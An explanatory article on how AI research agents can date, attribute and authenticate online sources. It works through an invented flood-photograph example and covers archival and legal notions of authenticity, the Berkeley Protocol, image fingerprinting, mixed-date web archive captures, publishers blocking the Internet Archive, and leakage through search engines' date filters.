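# Teaching AI Research Agents to Date, Attribute and Authenticate Their Sources

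## What it takes to know where a source came from

An AI research agent takes a question, searches the web, opens some of the pages it finds, and writes an answer or report that cites them. The citations help readers check what each statement is based on only if the agent has correctly worked out when each source was made, who made it, whether it is genuine and, for a picture or video, whether it shows what its caption says. Archivists, historians, courts and open-source investigators (people who work from material anyone can find online) have methods for establishing these facts, but how well research agents can use those methods is a newer question.

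In an invented example, someone asks a research agent in November 2026 how high the water rose when the river flooded the town of Eastmere on 14 October. The agent finds a page on the website of the local paper, the *Eastmere Courier*, with a photograph of the High Street under water up to the windowsills. The caption reads "High Street under water", and the search result carries the date 14 October 2026. The agent writes: "On 14 October 2026 the water reached the windowsills on the High Street, as a photograph by the *Eastmere Courier* shows."

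In that sentence, the agent makes claims about five things: who took the photograph, when, where, whether anyone has altered it, and whether the caption (and the agent's reading of it) matches what was in front of the camera. The agent can be wrong about any one of these and right about the rest. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists, lists similar basic checks. It adds the motive for making the item, and it starts with whether the item is the original or a copy. That is a good first check for the flood photograph too, because the *Courier* didn't take it.

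### What a research agent sees

To produce its sentence, the agent turned the user's question into search queries, opened some of the results, and kept notes on what it read. It then decided whether to search again, and eventually stopped and wrote. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research work, describes many kinds of agents as converging on this loop. A retrieval-augmented model is simpler. A program gives it the documents from a search, and it answers from those.

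*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a research agent whose search results each consist of a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short piece of text from or about the page. When the agent opens a page, it receives the content as web code or extracted text. The description includes no separate field for a date or an author, so the agent has to find both in the text, if they are there at all.

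Commercial tools can add a date to a search result, but it may not be the date a reader would assume. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function offered with its Claude AI models, defines each result's "page_age" field as the time the site was last updated. This date is easy to confuse with others. In the documentation's example, a search for the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date returns a Wikipedia article with a page age of 30 April 2025, and Shannon was born on 30 April 1916. The final citation includes the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, but has no field for a date or for who made the source.

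Opening the page helps less than one would hope. The February 2026 version of the tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the agent the page's text and a timestamp for the retrieval, but the text may come from a stored copy that is older than the live page. The tool handles only text and PDF files, so the agent in the flood case would get the caption and the surrounding text but not the photograph. The agent can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or an earlier search result. Anthropic has this rule for security, but it stops the agent from putting a web archive's address in front of a page's address to find older copies, as investigators ordinarily do. Developers can give an agent better tools, including ones that download images and query archives.

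Information also goes missing in the notes. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which some agents read pages and extract what their task description asks for, another merges the extracts into a short report, and a writer composes the final text from those reports. If the task description asked for the height of the water but not the date of the photograph, any information the page had about that date probably never reaches the writer.

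Some agents don't always open their sources. Yu and colleagues ran two models on 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, and had a third model label what went wrong. MiroThinker-30B relied on snippets without inspecting the sources in 17 tasks, and GPT-5-mini did so in 20. Websites also blocked MiroThinker-30B as an automated visitor at 392 of its 4,666 steps. Neither model is near the frontier, and stronger ones may well rely less on snippets, but sites that block automated visitors will block them too.

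### The dates a source can carry

The case is invented, so the photograph's full history is known. A resident, Ruth Hale, took it during an earlier flood in February 2020 and posted it online. The *Courier* used it, with Hale's permission, on a page of flood advice. In October 2026, with the river rising again, an editor added new emergency phone numbers to that page.

| Date | What happened then | Flood photograph |
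|---|---|---|
| Event | The thing shown or described took place | 9 February 2020 |
| Making | Someone took the picture or wrote the text | 9 February 2020 |
| Upload | Someone put a particular copy online | 10 February 2020 (Hale's post) |
| First publication | The cited page first went public | 11 February 2020 |
| Archive capture | A web archive saved a copy of the page | 3 March 2020 |
| Last edit | Someone last changed the page | 14 October 2026 |
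| Retrieval | The agent's tool fetched the page | 20 November 2026 |

The search tool supplied the date the page was last edited, and the agent treated it as the date the photograph was taken. It therefore attributed a photograph of the 2020 flood to the flood of 2026. Most of the citation is accurate. The page exists, the photograph is genuine, the street is in Eastmere, and the search result is dated 14 October 2026. A reader who clicks through will find a flooded High Street and a page updated that day, and will probably accept the citation.

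An agent that mistakes the retrieval date for the publication date will make every source look recent. If it mistakes an archive's capture date for the date of first publication, it may make a page look newer than it is, since the archive may have first captured the page years after it was published. Unlike a photograph, a text can be produced decades after the event it records, as with a 2026 book about a flood in 1953.

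A source's origin can be unclear even when the original file is available. In the barristers' magazine Counsel, contributors to a guide for judges on online imagery describe a video whose metadata (the information stored with a file about its making and handling) had two different creation dates. The researchers who examined it concluded that one was when someone saved the file to a computer and the other was when the footage was made.

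### Provenance, attribution, authenticity and integrity

Provenance is the history of a source: who made it, when and where, and through whose hands it reached the reader. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines it similarly, covering an item's origins, custody and ownership. The flood photograph's provenance runs from Hale's phone to Hale's post to the *Courier*'s page. Attribution is the narrower task of naming the person or body that made a source or first stated a claim. The agent got the attribution wrong when it credited the publisher with the photographer's work.

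A source is authentic if it is what it purports to be, and it has integrity if it has not been altered since a stated moment. The moment needs to be stated because, if Hale cropped the picture before posting it, the *Courier*'s copy could be unaltered since the upload and still differ from what the phone recorded.

A source can also have integrity without authenticity, meaning that it has not been altered since its release but is not what it purports to be. In 2014 millions of people watched and shared a video of a small boy rescuing a girl from gunfire in Syria, and leading news organisations reported it as true. A professional film crew had shot it in Malta, according to the article in Counsel.

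Neither property makes the contents true. If the mayor of Eastmere signs a statement that the water reached two metres when the river gauge showed 1.4, the statement is authentic but false. A prankster might also forge a letter from the river authority and include the correct figure of 1.4 metres to make it convincing. An agent that cites the letter for that figure has written a true sentence, but the letter is worthless as evidence, and exposing the forgery doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

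Professions use the word "authenticity" differently. The Society of American Archivists warns in its entry *authenticity* that an authentic record need not have reliable content, and quotes the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, who separates three senses. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has guaranteed it. It is diplomatically authentic if its author followed the practice of the time and place it names and the right person signed it. It is historically authentic if it attests to things that really happened. The mayor's statement can therefore be diplomatically authentic without being historically authentic. Archivists who preserve digital files often use the word more narrowly, to mean that nobody has changed an item since an archive collected it, or that a record exists of every change.

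In American courts, Rule 901 requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a finding that it "is what the proponent claims it is". Johnson (2025) argues in *What Authentication Requires* that this phrase is ambiguous and that courts seldom notice. The leading example is a California murder case, decided under a similar state rule. Police found photographs of handguns on the defendant's phone, including one of the defendant holding two guns. The defence objected that nobody had shown that the guns were real or that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court admitted the photographs because the prosecution had claimed only that they were "gun photos found on defendant's phone". On Johnson's reading of the cases, most courts appear to also require proof of every fact on which the item's relevance depends. Johnson thinks the California court's narrower reading is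 right.

Both readings are useful to a research agent. On the narrow one, what the agent must establish depends on what its sentence asserts. "A photograph on the *Courier*'s website shows the High Street under water" needs hardly any checking, but for "a photograph taken on 14 October 2026" the agent must establish when the photograph was taken. The user asked about the flood of October 2026, though, and the first sentence helps answer that question only if the photograph dates from then. So even if the agent claims less, it still has to date the photograph to answer the user.

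Testing whether a source is authentic is still easier than an open inquiry into where it came from. The archivists' entry quotes Clifford Lynch, who says such a test checks a specific claim, such as whether a named person wrote a document, without having to establish who did. An agent may be able to rule out the *Courier* as the photographer without finding out that it was Hale.

### The Berkeley Protocol

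The closest thing to a common manual for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, issued in an advance version in 2020 and in final form in 2022. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it after workshops that began in 2009 and more than 150 consultations with experts. It is meant for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. They often arrive long after the events or cannot reach the place at all, so they depend on what others have posted. Because their findings may be used in court, some of the protocol's requirements are stricter than those journalists usually follow. A research agent has the same handicap as these investigators, since it can't visit a place to check a source's claims about it.

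The Protocol divides verification into three kinds of analysis, and investigators are supposed to compare the results for consistency.

**Source analysis** examines where an item came from and how far to trust whoever supplied it. It covers attribution, the supplier's record, independence and possible motives, and how soon after the event a text was written. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley recommend saying "first copy found online" rather than "the first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared the item in private messages before it surfaced. They also note that not knowing the author generally does not rule out authentication, because other methods remain. The years of Eastmere pictures on Hale's account would count in the photograph's favour. According to Counsel, the account that first posted the Syrian video had never posted anything like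 it before, which was odd because people filming that war tended to post constantly.

**Technical analysis** examines a file's metadata, any signs of alteration and, for a web page, the underlying code. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads, and when they convert a file, any metadata that survives may describe the converted version rather than the original. So even an investigator with full access to the file may find little, and an agent that gets only text will find almost nothing.

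**Content analysis** examines what the item shows or states. Investigators look for landmarks, work out the place and time from visible details, check for contradictions within the item, and compare it with outside facts such as the weather on a given day. Bare trees along the High Street would be a reason to doubt a date in mid-October. If the item is a video of someone talking, investigators first authenticate the video and then verify what the person says in it.

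The agent's mistake in Eastmere would pass many of these checks. The file is clean, Hale is a credible source and the street is correct; only the date is wrong. Counsel reports that old material with a caption tying it to a current event is the most common kind of inauthentic imagery its contributors see, and researchers now study it as a separate problem. The Protocol also has rules for capturing pages, computing hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) and recording custody, which matter when someone disputes that a document is genuine.

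### Dating by limits

Often nobody can find the exact date a source was made, but an investigator can usually find the earliest and latest possible dates. The earliest comes from anything in the source that did not exist before a certain time, and the latest from anything that shows the source already existed by a certain time.

Suppose the agent does get hold of the photograph, and a bakery sign is visible in it. The bakery opened in June 2018, so the picture is no older than that. The oldest copy the agent can find is Hale's post of 10 February 2020, so it is no younger than that. Further clues count only if they tighten the range. A footbridge from 2016 in the background adds nothing, and neither does the archive capture of March 2020. In general, if some clues give dates *a*₁, *a*₂, … before which nobody could have made the item, and others give dates *b*₁, *b*₂, … after which nobody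 could have, then the date of making *t* satisfies

max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …) ≤ *t* ≤ min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …).

If the left side is later than the right, at least one clue is wrong or the agent has misread it. An older bakery may have had the same sign, or the date on the post may be false.

The range is about 20 months wide, but that is narrow enough to show that the citation is wrong, because October 2026 lies far outside it. The agent can tell this without knowing Hale's name or the exact day.

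Within the range, the agent has to give probabilities. If the river flooded the High Street in December 2018 and again in February 2020, and Hale posted the picture the day after the second flood, the agent might assign a probability of 0.8 to the second flood. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such estimates as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and an estimate of 0.8 for a claim that proves true scores 0.04.

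## Finding where a page, claim or image first appeared

In the Eastmere example, an older copy of the flood photograph was enough to show that the agent's citation was wrong. Investigators routinely look for older copies, and they search in much the same way for a photograph, a sentence or a whole web page. The result is the item's earliest known appearance, meaning the oldest copy anyone has found so far.

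### The search, step by step

1. Search for the exact wording, or for images with matching pixels.
2. Sort the results by date, as far as they have dates.
3. Open the oldest ones and confirm that each really contains the item.
4. Check each date by a second route.
5. Follow credits and links backwards to older copies, and search again from those.
6. Stop when the trail ends or the question is settled, and record where that was.

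To trace a text, an agent should usually search for two or three short, unusual fragments rather than one long passage, because an exact-phrase search misses any copy in which an editor changed even one word of the phrase. Misspellings and odd figures are useful search terms because people who copy a text tend to copy those too. When a claim has spread in different wording, the agent has to search for the names and numbers in it and rely more on links and credits.

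Sorting by date is only useful for deciding what to open first. The date on a search result may be the date of the last edit, as it was in Eastmere, and search engines' date filters can be wrong too. The agent can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on that date. For a blog post dated 2023, this could be a web archive's copy from that year or a dated reply by someone else.

How far back the agent needs to search depends on the question. Any securely dated copy from before 14 October 2026 disproves the claim that someone took the flood photograph on that day, and the agent could stop there. To name the photographer, it has to trace the photograph to its original source. The agent's record should include the search terms, the search engines and archives used, the addresses and dates of the oldest copies found, and the day of the search, so that someone else can continue the work.

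### What the oldest copy proves

A copy from 2023 proves only that the item existed by 2023. The item may have been new then or ten years old. The oldest dated copy found so far therefore sets the latest date the item could have first appeared, and further searching can only move that date earlier.

Suppose the agent in the flood case now has the image file and a reverse image search tool. At first, it can establish only that the photograph existed on 20 November 2026, when it fetched the *Courier*'s page. It then finds three pieces of evidence that the photograph existed earlier.

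| What the agent has found | How it got there | Latest possible date |
|---|---|---|
| The *Courier*'s live page | The original web search | 20 November 2026 |
| A copy on an insurance broker's blog | Reverse image search | 6 November 2023 |
| An archived copy of the *Courier*'s page | Looking up the page's address in a web archive | 3 March 2020 |
| Ruth Hale's post | A credit to Hale on the archived page, missing from the live one | 10 February 2020 |

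The blog already shows that the photograph can't be of the October 2026 flood. The agent keeps searching to find out which flood it does show. If it next finds a copy from 12 February 2020, nothing changes. Even the date of the last copy it finds isn't the date the photograph was taken, since Hale posted it a day later.

The latest possible date does move later again if one of the dates turns out to be wrong and the agent has to withdraw it. Because the method picks the earliest date, a single date that is wrongly early decides the result, however many correct ones there are. A date that is wrongly late does much less harm, since it only makes the limit looser than it could be. If the broker's blog had shown 2013 by mistake, the agent would have ruled out the correct flood. (The bakery sign in the picture, which can't be older than 2018, would have exposed that particular error.)

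Web archives can record impossible capture dates. In the essay *Guest Post*, Nelson (2020), a computer scientist who studies web archives, shows an archived page from 2006 with one component supposedly captured on 1 January 1970. Many computer clocks count time from that date, which is about two decades before the web existed.

### How image fingerprints find copies

Reverse image search has to find copies of a picture even when their files differ, because social media platforms recompress most of what people upload. An ordinary hash can't match these copies because any small change to an image completely changes its hash, as *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains. A perceptual hash, or image fingerprint, is a short code that stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same.

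*MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image dataset, describes pHash, a common method for comparing pictures. A program turns each picture grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, and rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the 64 numbers that describe the coarsest patterns, and turns each into a 1 or a 0 depending on which side of their median it falls. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their 64-bit codes differ. In the *MONET* dataset, groups of pictures at a distance of 2 looked identical, and a distance of 4 still picked up copies with slightly different resolution or colour. At larger distances, the method began to group unrelated pictures with similar layouts.

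The fingerprint describes only where the large light and dark areas of the picture lie. Compression barely affects that, but a large crop moves every area to a new place in the frame, and mirroring swaps left and right. A screenshot adds a status bar, buttons and text around the picture, so the program computes a fingerprint of the whole screen. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) compares three fingerprinting algorithms developed for large technology companies: PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. All three survived compression but failed on mirrored images, and PhotoDNA and PDQ also failed on cropped ones.

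An agent can get around some of this by cropping a screenshot down to the photograph, flipping the image, or searching for a distinctive part of it. Newer systems use neural networks, some trained specifically to recognise altered copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested fingerprints of both kinds on collections of up to 98,985 images. With the threshold set to allow one false match per ten million comparisons, the best detector found 75.5% of the altered copies.

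At a false-match rate of one in ten million, each search of an index of ten billion pictures would still produce about 1,000 false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues also point out that general-purpose networks, which represent what a picture is of, can match different photographs of the same object. In the flood case, someone else's picture of the same street in a 2012 flood could look like an older copy of Hale's. The agent would have to compare details such as the parked cars before accepting the earlier date.

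### What a web archive saves

Live pages change and disappear, so the oldest surviving copy is often in a web archive. The largest belongs to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine lets anyone look up a page by address and date. Fines Schlumberger (2026) reports in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* that the archive saves more than a billion addresses a day and passed a trillion archived pages in October 2025. Its main crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, saves each one with a timestamp.

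A capture is a copy of what a web server sent to a crawler at one moment. It shows that the page was public by then, so everything in the saved file must have existed by the capture date.

Many other institutions run archives, and an agent can search them together through Memento, a standard published in 2013. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) sets out its terms. A memento is an archived copy of a page or file, its Memento-Datetime is the moment of capture, and a TimeMap is a list of all the mementos for one address. An aggregator merges these lists from several archives, and the oldest entry is the earliest known capture of that address. The agent can also ask for the copy closest to a chosen date. Both tasks require a tool that can query archives.

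Someone may have added a passage or picture to a page after its earliest capture. The agent can find out when with a binary search of the captures. It opens the middle capture, checks whether the passage or picture is there, and repeats the search in the earlier half if it is or the later half if it isn't. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) used this method to find when links first appeared on pages. It took fewer than 15 steps even for CNN's home page, which had more than 23,000 captures. The method can miss the first appearance if an editor removed the passage and later restored it. On the *Courier*'s page, it would show the photograph in place from March 2020 and the new phone numbers only from October 2026.

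Captures often also record when the server reported that the file last changed. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages*, give the example of an image that was captured in February 2006 and whose server dated its last change to February 2003. If the server was right, the image existed three years before the capture. SalahEldeen and Nelson warn that many servers deliberately give dates that are too recent, to make search engines visit more often. The file still existed by such a date, so the date remains a correct but less precise limit on when the file first appeared.

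### Why one archived page can contain several years

A browser assembles a web page from separate files, such as images, each time someone opens it. An archive's crawler also fetches those files separately, sometimes hours or days apart, partly to avoid overloading the site. When someone later opens the archived page, the archive shows the capture of each file that it can find closest in time to the capture of the page, which may not be very close.

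Ainsworth and colleagues examined a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive had captured on 9 December 2004. The archive displayed a single date for the whole page, but it had captured the page's 128 embedded parts at times ranging from 1.8 months before the page to 8.1 years after it. As a result, forecast icons for cloud and rain appeared next to a satellite image of clear skies from nine months later.

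To date a picture on an archived page, the agent therefore needs the picture's own capture date. Call the page's capture date *T*₀, the picture's capture date *T*, and the date the server gave for the picture's last change *L*. The framework in the 2014 paper includes these rules:

- If *L* ≤ *T*₀ < *T*, the picture already existed in this form when the archive captured the page.
- If *T*₀ < *L* ≤ *T*, it did not, and the archived page is misleading.
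- If *T*₀ < *T* and the server gave no date for the last change, the picture probably did not exist in this form at *T*₀, though two identical captures from before and after *T*₀ would show that it did.
- If *T* < *T*₀, the picture existed before the page's capture date, but someone may have replaced it in between.

The second find in the flood example shows that the photograph existed by 3 March 2020 only if the archive also captured the image file that day. If it had captured the page that day but the image in June 2024, with no record of when the file last changed, the archived page would prove only that the photograph existed by June 2024. The *Courier* could have put a new picture at the same address between those dates. The Wayback Machine sometimes fills a gap in an archived page with the file now on the live web.

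In 2015, Ainsworth and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using a sample of 4,000 addresses, of which archives held 2,756. They concluded that at least 5% of archived pages contained a part that provably didn't exist in that form on the page's date. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because about 5% of the parts on the average page were provably wrong in this way, and most pages have many parts. Drawing on several archives raised the average share of parts present from 76.1% to 80.2%, but it also raised the share of parts that were probably wrong for the date from 2.5% to 5.3%.

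### Misleading and forged captures

Mistakes of this kind can be hard to see even for people who are looking for them. Nelson describes an archived post from the old blog of Joy Reid, an American television host. The post appeared to have no comments because its text and the script that counted its comments came from different times, and the script displayed zero when it found no entry for the post. The page didn't look broken, and Nelson thinks nobody else worked out the cause, although many people were inspecting Reid's archived pages at the time.

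Nelson also argues that someone could forge an archived page. Scripts saved with a page run again when a reader opens the archived copy, and they can load material from the live web. A page's author could therefore write a script today that changes what the archived copy displays next year. Someone working at an archive could also alter its files. The Internet Archive computes hashes when it captures files, but in 2020 its ordinary pages didn't display them, and generally no independent body held a copy to check against. For a single page, Nelson counted 103 archived files spread over 20 storage files.

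David Rosenthal, a digital preservation researcher whose blog published Nelson's essay, had criticised the original talk. He argued that the Wayback Machine is significantly more trustworthy about the past than the live web is, and that most of the problems concern how archives display pages, not what they store. Nelson could point to no major real-world attack and described the threat of large disinformation attacks launched from archives as still theoretical. So for most of an agent's work, mixed dates are the more likely problem. Reading the saved text without running the page's scripts reduces both risks, and a capture by a second archive is a useful check. Archives sometimes share holdings, though, so two entries with the same timestamp may be one capture listed twice.

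American courts differ on how much proof an archived page needs. *Old websites seldom die*, Peplinski's guide for Michigan lawyers, lists many that have taken judicial notice of Wayback Machine pages, meaning that they accepted the content without further proof. In a 2014 trademark-style dispute over a phrase, a federal judge in Michigan used the Wayback Machine to look up the parties' old websites. But the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit declined to take judicial notice in 2022, and some courts require a sworn statement from someone who knows how the crawler works. The Internet Archive supplies a standard one for a fee. Hearsay objections to archived pages have often failed, since some courts regard a capture as a machine-made image rather than a person's statement.

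Peplinski finds the extra requirements unnecessary because a crawler makes no decisions and can't alter what it captures. That argument is good for a single saved file but weaker for a whole page as the Wayback Machine displays it, because software assembles the page from captures that may be years apart. If a case depended on a picture in an archived page, the date at the top of the screen wouldn't be enough to date the picture.

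### The "carbon date" tool

An early attempt to automate this search is now mostly of historical interest. The tool that SalahEldeen and Nelson released in 2013, called "carbon date", took a web address and collected up to six dates for it:

- when someone first shortened the address with the link service Bitly
- when someone first tweeted it, according to the Twitter search service Topsy
- when a web archive first captured it
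- when Google's crawler had visited it
- when its server said it had last changed
- when a link to it first appeared on another page

The tool then chose the earliest date. For the Memento project's website, it returned September 2009, the date of the first archive capture. The latest date it found was April 2012, when the page was last changed according to the server.

SalahEldeen and Nelson tested the tool on 1,200 pages whose real dates they had established. It gave a date for 910 of them (75.9%) and the correct day for 393 (32.78% of all the pages, or about 43% of those it dated). The tool reports a latest possible date as if it were the date of creation, so it gets the right day only if someone shared, linked to or crawled the page on the day it went up. Archives alone would have done worse, because they hold only some pages, often capture them late, and sometimes keep new captures private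 for 6 to 12 months.

Google and Topsy together supplied the closest date for two thirds of the pages the tool could date. Apple bought Topsy at the end of 2013 and closed it two years later, and Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Bitly's records were already less useful for new pages by the time of the study, because Twitter had switched to its own link shortener. The 2013 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do today. An agent using the same approach would depend more heavily on web archives, which now have growing gaps.

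### News sites that block the Internet Archive

In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that 241 news sites disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Deck and Tameez (2026) reported in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that the number had risen to 382 by May. Of those, 342 were local outlets, and 93% of the sites were in the United States. This appears to be the latest count, as Fines Schlumberger still used the May figure for local sites on 25 November 2026.

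The counts of 241 and 382 aren't directly comparable, because Deck and Tameez started from a database of 1,167 news sites, then in May added sites they had checked themselves and extended the list of crawlers. They counted requests in robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to avoid some or all of its pages. The Internet Archive stopped treating these files as binding in 2017, although according to heise's *Fighting AI training* it seems to be respecting the recent requests. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that it doesn't use one of the crawlers on the list. A site in the count may therefore still have some captures.

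Some publishers have gone further than a robots.txt request. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the New York Times blocks the archive's crawlers, while the Guardian has removed its article pages from the Wayback Machine's address search but left its home and topic pages. The Wayback Machine returned a message that the Des Moines Register's address was excluded. Such an exclusion is worse for an agent than a gap in new captures, because it can also hide captures the archive already holds.

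The publishers are blocking the archive mainly because AI companies might take their articles from it without permission or payment. A Guardian executive told Nieman Lab that the archive's programming interface would be an obvious place for such companies to collect text in bulk. The New York Times says AI companies are already using its archived articles, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The same article cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its content through the Wayback Machine.

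Graham calls the fears unfounded and the Wayback Machine "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. The Internet Archive tells publishers that it limits the rate of requests, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns. That doesn't fully address their concern, since they would have to rely on the archive to protect their articles. But when papers block the archive, researchers and reporters, including the papers' own reporters, lose copies they use to check what a page used to contain.

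Captures can also fail for reasons unrelated to blocking. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, found that captures of 100 news sites' home pages fell by 87% between May and October 2025, after what they describe as a breakdown in some archiving projects. According to Briefly's summary of their findings, the Wayback Machine has no capture of the Kyiv Post's home page from 7 September 2025, the day of a large Russian drone attack on Kyiv. The first capture after the attack is from the next day.

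A gap like that makes a latest possible date less precise, but still correct. For example, a story that was on the Kyiv Post's home page on 7 September existed by 8 September.

Gaps in an archive are more misleading when an agent uses captures to work out which of two sites published first. Suppose a local paper blocks the archive and a website that copies its stories doesn't. The archive captures the copy within hours and never captures the original, so the copying site looks like the source. Before comparing capture dates, the agent should check whether either site blocks crawlers or has had its pages excluded from the archive. If the paper blocks them, the agent can report that the earliest archived copy is on the other site, but it can't conclude from the archive that the story started there.

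## Dating web pages and texts

An older copy of a photograph or sentence is only as useful as its date is reliable. Before relying on the 2023 date on the insurance broker's blog in the Eastmere case, the agent should find out who or what put it there, because different people and programs set the dates on a page for different purposes.

### Where a page's dates come from

| Signal | Who sets it | How it goes wrong | How to cross-check it |
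|---|---|---|---|
| Printed date | A writer, an editor or the page template | It is missing, gives only the last update, or leaves the order of day and month unclear | Compare it with the metadata and with archived copies |
| Structured metadata | Usually the publishing software | The time zone is wrong, or a trivial edit resets the date | Compare it with the printed date and the address |
| Date in the address | The publishing software, when someone creates the page | It stays the same when the text changes | Look for later events in the text |
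| Server headers | The web server | The server reports a falsely recent change | Use the date only as a latest limit |
| Search engine's date | The search engine, by estimate | It may be the date of publication or of an update | Open the page and look for both |
| Events in the text | Nobody; the agent infers a date from them | The event was only planned, or an editor added the passage later | Date the event, then find the passage's first archive capture |

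Google's guide for site owners recommends showing a date with a label such as "Posted" or "Last updated", and including matching dates in the page's code, in fields named datePublished and dateModified. These fields help an agent distinguish the publication date from the date of the last update, which a single printed date can confuse. Converting a time to another time zone can also change the date. The guide's example gives a publication time of 8 a.m. on 20 July 2021 in a time zone eight hours ahead of universal time, where it was midnight. If the publisher had posted the story an hour earlier, a program that converted the time to universal time would have dated it 19 July.

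Some errors are larger. In February 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, people found news articles about it that Google had dated two or three days before it happened. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Wants To Get Date Timestamps Accurate In Search Results* (2018), Google's Danny Sullivan blamed publishers' mistakes and time zones. A time zone error moves a date by about a day at most, so it can't fully explain a gap of two or three days. An agent could have caught the error from the text alone, because the articles described an event that happened after the dates Google gave them.

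Publishers also have a reason to make old stories look new, because search engines often favour fresh pages. According to Search Engine Land's *Google explains how dates within search results snippets work*, some publishers have, intentionally or not, led Google News to treat stories as more recent than they were.

The date in an address is harder to refresh, because changing an address breaks the links to it. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) describes a program that checks the address first, such as that of a CNN wildfire story containing 2017/12/09. The program then checks the page's code. If it still can't date an archived copy, it uses the server headers that some archives save.

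Headers are lines of information that a server sends with a page. One gives the time of the request and another may give the time the file last changed, but neither is a publication date. SalahEldeen and Nelson reproduce the headers of a blog post whose address contains the date 11 February 2012, but the server dated its last change to 27 February 2013. Only 134 of the 1,200 pages in their test had a last-modified date that the tool could use.

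Software can extract a page's date, with mixed results. The entry for the tool htmldate on PyPI, an index of Python software, includes a 2020 comparison of such tools on 225 pages that all contained an identifiable date. Accuracy ranged from 39% for newspaper3k to 89% for htmldate in its most thorough mode. In that mode htmldate returned a date for every page, so about one in nine was wrong. Many pages have no date to find. The software in *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013) could extract a date for only about 33% of the addresses in its collection.

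The agent can't count matching dates as separate evidence, because the printed date, the metadata and the search engine's date often all come from one entry in the publisher's database. A better check is a source independent of the publisher's software, such as an archive capture.

### What search engines' date filters let through

An agent checking whether a photograph was online by a certain date can limit a web search to older pages. Google's help page says its `before:` operator finds documents "last updated before a particular date", but in practice the operator is less strict. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025), Sullivan wrote in May 2025 that the operator was still in beta after six years and that site owners have no standard way of giving dates. Before the operator existed, *Date‐restricted queries in web search engines* (Lewandowski, 2004) found that date-restricted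 searches on Google, Teoma and Yahoo! didn't work properly.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much later information gets through search engines' date filters. They were studying retrospective forecasting, in which researchers test an AI forecaster on questions whose answers they already know. The test is fair only if the forecaster sees nothing from after the day the question opened.

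The study used 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the question's opening date served as the cutoff for search results. About 100 pages per question were collected with Google's before: operator. DuckDuckGo's date-range filter supplied about 90 per question for the 389 questions with usable results. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each page and scored any information later than the cutoff on a scale from 0 (none, or nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer itself).

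| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| The same, for questions that opened in 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| The same, for questions that opened in 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

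The rate is higher for older questions, probably because people have had longer to change the pages.

El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways later information got through the filter. The simplest is that someone had updated the page. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile-test database that had gone online in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. Another result for the same question was an article from 2016. Its text contained no later information, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

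A page can also leak later information when its own date is wrong. For a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024, the filter returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that double-checked search results against the pages' own dates would have accepted it. Finally, a page can reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline included no war, so a forecaster could infer that there hadn't been one.

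The addresses of these pages would have helped in one case and misled in another. The address of the CNN timeline contains 2025/06, which is too late for a 2021 cutoff. The address of the page that mentioned Finland contains "election2020", which would have seemed to confirm the false date.

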